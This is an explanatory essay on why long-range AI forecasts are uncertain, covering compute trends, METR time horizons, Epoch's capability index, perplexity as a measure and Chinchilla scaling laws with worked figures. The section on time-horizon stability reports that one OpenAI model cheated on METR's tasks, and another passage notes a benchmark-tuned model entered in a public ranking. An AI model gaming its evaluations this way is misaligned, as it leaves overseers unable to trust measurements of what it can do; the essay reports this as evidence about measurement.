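# Why AI progress is hard to forecast: the missing theory, hardware shocks and the methods that remain usable

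## What is forecast, and the argument that it is hard

AI forecasting means estimating how capable AI systems will be at a future date, or how much money and hardware will go into building them. Governments use these estimates to set policy, investors to decide where to invest, and AI companies to plan research. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets, extend past trends, or build models in which more computing power makes AI more capable. Many forecasts give a date, such as the year by which there is an even chance that machines outperform people at every task. The time between today and that date is the forecast's lead time.

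One argument is that long-range forecasts of AI progress deserve little trust, because nobody has a well-tested theory of what makes AI improve and because the hardware behind the improvement can change abruptly. If this is right, it is as much a reason to doubt confident predictions of late dates as of early ones, so it does not imply that AI will progress slowly.

### Three kinds of target

Some forecasts concern the inputs to AI development, such as spending or the amount of computation the largest training run of 2028 will use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Inputs are the easiest target to count, but even their past values can be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates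 that Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Other forecasts concern measured performance, usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, AI models would solve by 2027 and by 2030. Anyone with access to the model and the problems can check such a forecast. But leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the top and the test no longer separates them, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation. A benchmark may well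 stop being useful before a ten-year forecast of its scores can be checked. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and turned into an audit of the evidence for them. It argues that a projected date is meaningful only if the observations behind it are comparable and the margin of error allows for changes in the measuring instrument.

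The forecasts that attract most attention concern events, such as the arrival of AI that can do most work. OpenAI's charter uses the definition "most economically valuable work", which Sarma and colleagues point out leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of that 69-year gap may reflect a real difference, since automating labor requires companies to adopt the machines as well as laboratories to build them. For the same reason, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

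A forecast of an event usually depends on forecasts of the other two targets. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the problem into how much computing power there will be at a given time and how that power will translate into capabilities. It calls the first question more tractable and the second hard to answer.

### How a model is trained, and on what

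A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how the program turns an input into an output. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers run enormous amounts of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm compares each output with the right one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. People can then use the model, a stage called inference. Many recent systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics and programming but takes more computation per question.

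Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into building or running an AI system, or the hardware capacity to do it. Engineers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a way to convert such a number into chips and money. They put the peak speed of one Nvidia H800 chip at just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and assume that most training achieves between 15% and 35% of that peak. At 25%, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 110 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, which is within their price range, the run would cost roughly $225 million.

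FLOP is an imprecise unit. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that an operation on 64-bit numbers is more work than one on 8-bit numbers, and that a step that multiplies and then adds can count as one operation or two. The choice of what to count can also change the trend. In a November 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold.

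Most of this work runs on GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics. Drawing a picture means doing the same simple calculation for many points at once, and training a neural network is similar, so a chip that does many calculations in parallel suits both. The chip's arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that the H800 gets less done than Nvidia's H100, which has the same peak speed, because the H800 moves data more slowly. HBM also makes AI depend on a narrow supply chain. It competes for factory capacity with ordinary memory chips, and three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the family of memory that includes HBM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

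Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes how developers use the same fleets of chips to do research, train models and run them for customers. The training run that produces a released model is a small part of the total. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% of it to the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%, with wide margins of error. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released.

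A forecaster who knows a company's total compute still does not know how much of it will go into improving the next model, because serving customers also takes compute. When chips are short, serving customers leaves fewer for experiments. In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that demand exceeds supply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that serving customers took at most 27% of a compute bill of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion.

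### Where the argument comes from

The complaint is older than today's language models. In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, examined the debates about runaway machine intelligence and job losses and found that people relied on different and mostly unstated ideas of how AI advances. He objected that theories of AI progress "are rarely specified in enough detail to enable systematic evaluation".

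Brundage wanted a model with hardware as a separate variable, and he described four links between hardware and software. Faster chips raise the performance that a given algorithm can reach. Better software lets developers spread one job over more chips. Faster chips and leaner code each shorten the time a task takes. Faster chips also let researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for algorithms. He concluded that scenarios of AI progress should account for uncertainty about hardware. Still, he noted that a simple exponential curve often describes a technology's progress surprisingly well, and he thought better models of AI progress were within reach.

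Five years later, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* that modeling AI progress had still "seen few efforts". Their paper sets out a research agenda based on a Delphi study, in which organizers collect experts' answers, send back a summary, and then ask for ratings. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 rated the resulting questions and methods from 1 to 5. The experts rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, at 4.62. The question of how effective long-term forecasting can be scored 4.1 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest mark of any question. The experts doubted that anyone could soon find out how well long-term forecasts work, though only nine of them scored that question and only eight scored the one about validation.

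### The argument in four steps

Put together, these worries make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A forecast with a long lead time needs either a tested theory or a trend whose causes will persist.
2. No theory of AI progress has passed such a test.
3. Hardware, a main cause of the trends, is open to shocks that the forecasting models do not contain.
4. So dated forecasts with long lead times deserve little confidence, while some methods that need less remain usable.

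Gruetzemacher and colleagues take "long" to mean more than five years. Over a few months, a forecaster can rely on chips already in place and models already in training, but a ten-year forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption that the trend will continue. Epoch AI's figure for growth in training compute is fivefold a year, which multiplies compute about ten-million-fold in a decade. The same increase would take 11.6 years at fourfold growth and 9 years at sixfold growth. The measured uncertainty in the growth rate therefore moves the date by less than two years in either direction. That is fairly precise, provided that growth continues, which the measurement doesn't guarantee. This premise is the most open to the charge of hindsight, because nobody can confirm that a trend's causes will persist until they have done so. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors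 on a chip, was a good guide for nearly 50 years, partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a roadmap.

The premise about theory is that no existing theory has passed an out-of-sample test, a check against results that its makers did not use to build it, over the range that a long forecast has to cover. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team included more than 100 experts, states that researchers "cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge". The best counterexample is the scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute. Genewein and colleagues call them highly predictive over a limited range.

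Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. They also estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give roughly elevenfold annual growth in effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for better methods. The two hardware factors account for a little over half of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Hardware's true share may be larger because, by Brundage's reasoning, some algorithmic progress depends on having chips for experiments.

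In this argument, a shock is an abrupt change in an input whose cause lies outside the forecasting model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) illustrates how a forecast can depend on such outside causes. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Growth in compute has arguably driven the rise in time horizons, and the paper calculates how much a slowdown would delay that rise. It takes OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030 as given, and the model cannot detect errors in them. The strongest evidence against the premise about shocks is that compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer, regardless of what happened in the chip market.

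The argument leaves room for some forecasts. Without knowing what will happen to chip factories in the 2030s, a forecaster can still extend a well-measured trend by a year or two, or say what follows if compute grows at a stated rate. Sarma and colleagues are skeptical of precise dates for human-level AI, but they find predictive signal in compute trends, capital investment and scaling laws. The step to "little confidence" is weakest where it assumes that a long lead time alone makes a forecast unreliable. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* reports mixed evidence on this. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance about five years out. But on slow-moving variables in world politics, experts looking 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect and a person who always answers "50%"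 gets 0.25.

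## What an adequate theory of AI progress would have to do

The complaint that nobody has a well-tested theory of AI progress needs a standard for what such a theory would be. Asking for a law of physics would be unfair, since almost no technology forecast has one behind it. For forecasting purposes, a theory is adequate if it passes four tests:

1. It has a stable measure of progress, so that a figure from 2023 and a figure from 2028 describe the same thing.
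2. It names the causes of progress and gives some idea of how much each contributes.
3. It passes out-of-sample tests.
4. It still holds when the inputs change, for example when growth in compute halves or researchers adopt a new way of training.

A curve can predict new results correctly for years and still fail as soon as an input changes. In AI, spending, chips and research effort have grown together, so different explanations of what drives progress fit the same historical data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* when they tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of bigger training runs. Their estimates of how much better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold a year, depending on which family of models they used for calibration.

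In 2015, Brundage wanted something close to these four tests. He objected that the benchmarks of the time were static. A score measures an AI system's performance at one moment, and without a variable for time or effort, nobody can predict the next score from it. Researchers also built benchmarks mainly to encourage work on a problem, and rarely tried to explain how progress on one benchmark relates to progress on another.

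Forecasters mostly use trends, fitted models and scenarios, all of which are weaker than a theory. A trend relates a quantity to time. A fitted model relates quantities to each other through a formula whose constants are estimated from data. Scaling laws are fitted models, and a fitted model can become a theory if its variables turn out to be causes and its constants hold outside the data used to fit it. A scenario describes one way the future might go. For example, *AI 2027* is a 2025 narrative in which AI systems rapidly automate AI research. A scenario can be worth planning for even if it is unlikely.

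### Moore's law as a test case

Moore's law has been useful for forecasting without being a theory. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The measure is excellent because engineers can count components. The out-of-sample record is long, although the change of rate counts against it a little. But the law only relates a count to a date. It leaves out causes such as factory costs and research budgets, so nobody could use it to work out what would happen if chipmakers halved their spending.

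Moore's own explanation for his law's success was social. Sarma and colleagues quote him as calling such a regularity, once established, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows it will fall behind if it doesn't keep up with the trend. By 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association was using the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and suppliers, investors and governments could plan around the same dates. Using the forecast to plan helped make it come true, but this effect lasts only as long as the industry can afford to keep to the schedule.

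Something similar may be happening in AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for the best score on a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and investors studying the same chart for signs that the boom is fading. But the comparison with Moore's law is imperfect, because a chipmaker could stay on Moore's curve only by making denser chips, whereas an AI company can raise a test score without making a correspondingly more capable model.

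### Why benchmark scores wear out

AI has no equivalent of a component to count, so researchers mostly measure progress by how many test questions a model answers correctly. Scores on such tests usually rise until the leading models are bunched near the top, as happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test came out in 2020, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. A forecaster who had predicted that rise perfectly would have learned little about which of today's models is better, or by how much.

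Test questions also leak into training data, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text and popular benchmarks are online. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to guess it. GPT-4 guessed correctly 57% of the time, and such guessing is far easier for a model that was trained on the questions. Developers can also tune a model to a test without any leak. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in the LM Arena ranking was experimental, optimized for conversational style, and substantially different from the one it released to the public.

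Harder tests help for a while. François Chollet designed the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI to resist memorization, and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, was meant to be harder. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was scoring roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Sarma and colleagues think it is unclear whether such scores reflect better abstract reasoning or better methods for this kind of puzzle.

### How METR computes a time horizon

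METR tried to avoid saturation with the time horizon, which replaces test scores with human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyze the method in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and rebuild it using METR's own data.

METR assembled 228 software tasks, each graded by a program. It timed software engineers on the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it could not get valid measurements and used an expert's estimate instead. It then ran each AI on the tasks, usually several times, and recorded the successes and failures.

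The next step is to fit a success curve for each AI:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes. The constant *α* is higher for a more capable AI, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* equals one half. At that length the left side of the equation is zero, so log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) = *α*/*β*. With made-up values of 3.6 for *α* and 0.6 for *β*, the horizon is 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64 minutes.

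Raising the required success rate to 80% makes the left side log 4, about 1.39, and cuts the same imaginary AI's horizon to about 13 minutes. Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that half the attempts may fail at the headline horizon, when reliability is what he thinks these systems lack.

METR estimates the horizons without using the models' release dates and only then plots them against those dates, so the exponential growth in the chart is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the main points on the curve: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

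### How stable the time horizon is

The 12-hour figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and it was running out of hard ones. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. By the time METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, only five of the 228 tasks were at least that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a number for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

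Even the estimates for older models can change. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 to 89 days, although the models had not changed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, by Fabricio Costa, compared seven systems measured with both suites and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. With only seven systems, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39, but the estimate agrees well with the change in METR's doubling time.

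Errors in the human task times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for such errors and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check one bias without more data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also change the doubling time.

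Equal steps on the chart also may not represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for an AI. They found that the curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for an AI regardless of their length. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Their curves also predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than METR's straight line did. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours, and extrapolating the chart that far assumes that there is neither.

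In some kinds of work, the time a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite video understanding, where METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success. They also cite a later study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that even the software tasks are unrealistic, because they must be gradable by a program and involve no other agents, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

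OpenAI's own figures give this objection some support. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. In February, a model had already passed a 50% success rate on METR's tasks of around 12 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and he argues that the gap is widening. His second claim is less secure because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If staff now give agents harder tasks, the success rate understates the improvement.

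In November 2026 METR published an update to its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse where success takes judgment. When METR had them design new evaluations, for instance, its staff found none of the designs useful.

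### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, kept the existing benchmarks and joined them together. Their model has a single equation:

score = *σ*(*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*))

*C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of a model, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of a benchmark, and *α<sub>b</sub>* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, provided that other models' results link the benchmarks they were run on. GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be placed on one scale even though no single benchmark would separate both of them from models of similar capability.

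Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale has no natural zero or unit, since adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. They therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

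The results agree fairly well with METR's. A simple formula for converting capability *C* to a time horizon in minutes, exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58), accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, the same as METR's figures. This is encouraging, but it's weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures lean toward tasks with checkable answers and a shared bias could produce some of the agreement.

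Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate, and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's internal version, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. In Anthropic's own version, its models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a METR investigation reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The index could not identify the cause of this acceleration. After looking into Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, METR concluded that most of the speed-up came from AI's own contribution to the work and that faster growth in training compute was not responsible.

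Ho and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A single number can't capture models' different strengths. Claude models, for example, do better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence on the result. They also think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. Finally, the scale depends on the S-curve they assume. A different curve would stretch the scale in different places, so half a unit near the top may not represent as much progress as half a unit near the bottom.

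A high place on Epoch AI's index doesn't guarantee that a model will do useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The missing compute figures

A theory that includes compute as a cause needs compute and capability figures for the same systems. Costa searched the public record for both, covering 62 systems (27 closed and 35 with downloadable weights) and using evidence up to August 12, 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

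All 35 open systems in Costa's sample had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026, and all 19 had a time horizon. So for most of the systems whose abilities METR has tracked, outsiders don't know how much compute went in. Costa did not try to list every release, so the exact shares would differ in another sample. But a forecaster can't treat the missing values as random, because companies decide what to disclose and METR decides what to measure. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases.

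The seven complete cases lie close enough to a line that someone could fit one. Costa warns against reading the line as a law, because the systems cluster in time and the effect of compute can't be separated from the effects of better algorithms, better data or more computation when the model answers. His record also depends heavily on METR, whose time-horizon program supplied 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results. A flaw shared by METR's tasks would affect all 52, and there is no second long-running program to compare them with.

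### Perplexity as an alternative

In late November 2026, the choice of measure became a policy dispute. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

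Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the ones that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The measure appeals to forecasters because it changes smoothly, works for both weak and strong models, and is closely related to the prediction error that scaling laws describe.

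Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. A company at the limit could still use reinforcement learning to improve its models on long tasks, because a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at guessing the next word.

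Kaplan's objection is strong for forecasting as well as for policy. Perplexity on a fixed, secret set of texts might be the steadiest measure available, but people want to know what AI will be able to do, and the link from perplexity to those abilities changes whenever training methods do. The time horizon is easier to interpret than perplexity but harder to keep constant.

### Whether forecasters need a theory at all

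Many forecasters would say they can manage without a theory. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) compares two ways to do this: extrapolating from what AI can do now, and reasoning from first principles about how hard a task is. Erdil considers extrapolation often more reliable for the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks that AI can't do at all, there is no trend to extend. In a 2013 economics paper on which jobs computers could take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do well where programmers could write explicit rules. Deep learning then produced systems that work without such rules. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng doesn't include programming, mathematics or question answering.

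Erdil prefers to reason from first principles about tasks AI cannot yet do, and he starts from the human brain. He estimates that it performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>24</sup> by the age of 30. The largest training runs have already used more than that, so AI still lacks an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations, a ceiling he takes from thermodynamics, while people have used between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> on AI. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between those figures and the ceiling. If the total grows a thousandfold from 10<sup>30</sup> by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 factors of ten below the ceiling, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true probability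 is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

This is a sketch of a theory. It names causes, and anyone can work out how slower growth in compute would change the answer, but it hasn't been tested. The 20% depends on the assumption of equal chances and on a ceiling that may be far above what evolution used. With a ceiling of 10<sup>40</sup>, the same calculation gives 30%. Erdil's examples are good evidence that long-range extrapolation misses new abilities, but they don't show that calculations like his predict when those abilities arrive.

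Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that the four tests are premature. They see signs in AI forecasting of what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't share standards for what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. If so, more data alone may not settle their disputes. For example, researchers disagree about whether new abilities emerge suddenly. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow, but the jump can disappear when researchers score the probability a model gives to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. People who expect surprises and people who expect steady progress can both cite this result.

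The diagnosis fits some disputes better than others. Nguyen and Fithian disagreed with METR about the shape of a curve, and they could settle much of that dispute by predicting held-out results from METR's public data under agreed scoring rules. Naam and METR disagree about whether tasks that a program can grade are evidence about ordinary work, and another 200 such tasks would not resolve that. Records of real work might resolve it, if companies published them in a form that outsiders could check.

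## Scaling laws as a partial theory

Scaling laws are the closest thing the field has to a theory of AI progress. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues showed that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as model size, training data and computing power increase over many orders of magnitude. Researchers have used scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs before starting them.

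The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest over 200 times the size of the smallest, and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N<sup>α</sup>* + *B*/*D<sup>β</sup>*

- *L* is the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Lower is better.
- *N* is the number of parameters, another word for the model's weights.
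- *D* is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that the model reads in training.
- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable.
- *A* and *α* set how much error comes from the model's limited size, and how fast that error shrinks as the model grows.
- *B* and *β* do the same for the limited amount of training text.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, because each parameter needs roughly two operations per token to make the prediction and four to work out the correction.

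### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

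If the developers had ten times the compute and split it evenly, model size and training text would each grow 3.16-fold. The predicted loss would then be 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118, or about 1.86. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, would fall from 6.9 to 6.5. The drop is small because most of the loss is the unavoidable *E*. The extra compute would remove about 29% of the loss that developers can reduce, and the next tenfold increase would remove a similar share of what is left.

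Developers can also use the formula to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Minimizing *L* while holding 6*ND* fixed gives a best model size that grows as compute to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*). When the two exponents are equal, that power is one half, and size and text should grow at the same rate. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's 2020 paper had instead recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Most large models of the time were trained on about 300 billion tokens, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%. This comparison tested the prediction, though Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two runs to compare at large scale.

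### How firm the constants are

The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors of the dots in a chart and refitted the formula. Rounding *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the error from limited text by about 13%. The original team later confirmed that its fitting program had also stopped too early. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

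| Constants | *E* | Predicted loss, Chinchilla | Predicted loss, ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

The differences in predicted loss look minor, but the value of *E* matters for long extrapolations. With the original unrounded constants, the predicted loss falls to 1.82 at about 55 times Chinchilla's compute, or about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which the largest runs have already exceeded. With the corrected constants, no amount of compute brings it meaningfully below 1.82, although the corrected *E* has a standard error of 0.03, so this floor is itself uncertain. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the general problem that very different constants can fit the same data almost equally well but give diverging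 predictions when extrapolated.

Small experiments can also mislead if researchers run them carelessly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. The result depended mostly on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly each error changes the weights. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, but Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when extrapolating the loss itself.

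Forecasts made with this care can be very accurate. Delphi is a series of open models that share one training recipe, and its developers registered a forecast for their largest run in advance. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, they predicted the run's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 300-fold increase takes about three and a half years. A forecast could look that far ahead only if the recipe stayed the same, and AI companies change their recipes sooner than that.

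### From loss to abilities

A forecaster who knows a future model's loss still has to predict what the model can do. Some researchers fit benchmark scores directly to compute, while others first predict the loss and then the score from the loss. Results have been mixed, and Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that researchers had not tested the earlier methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are closer to what people now want to forecast.

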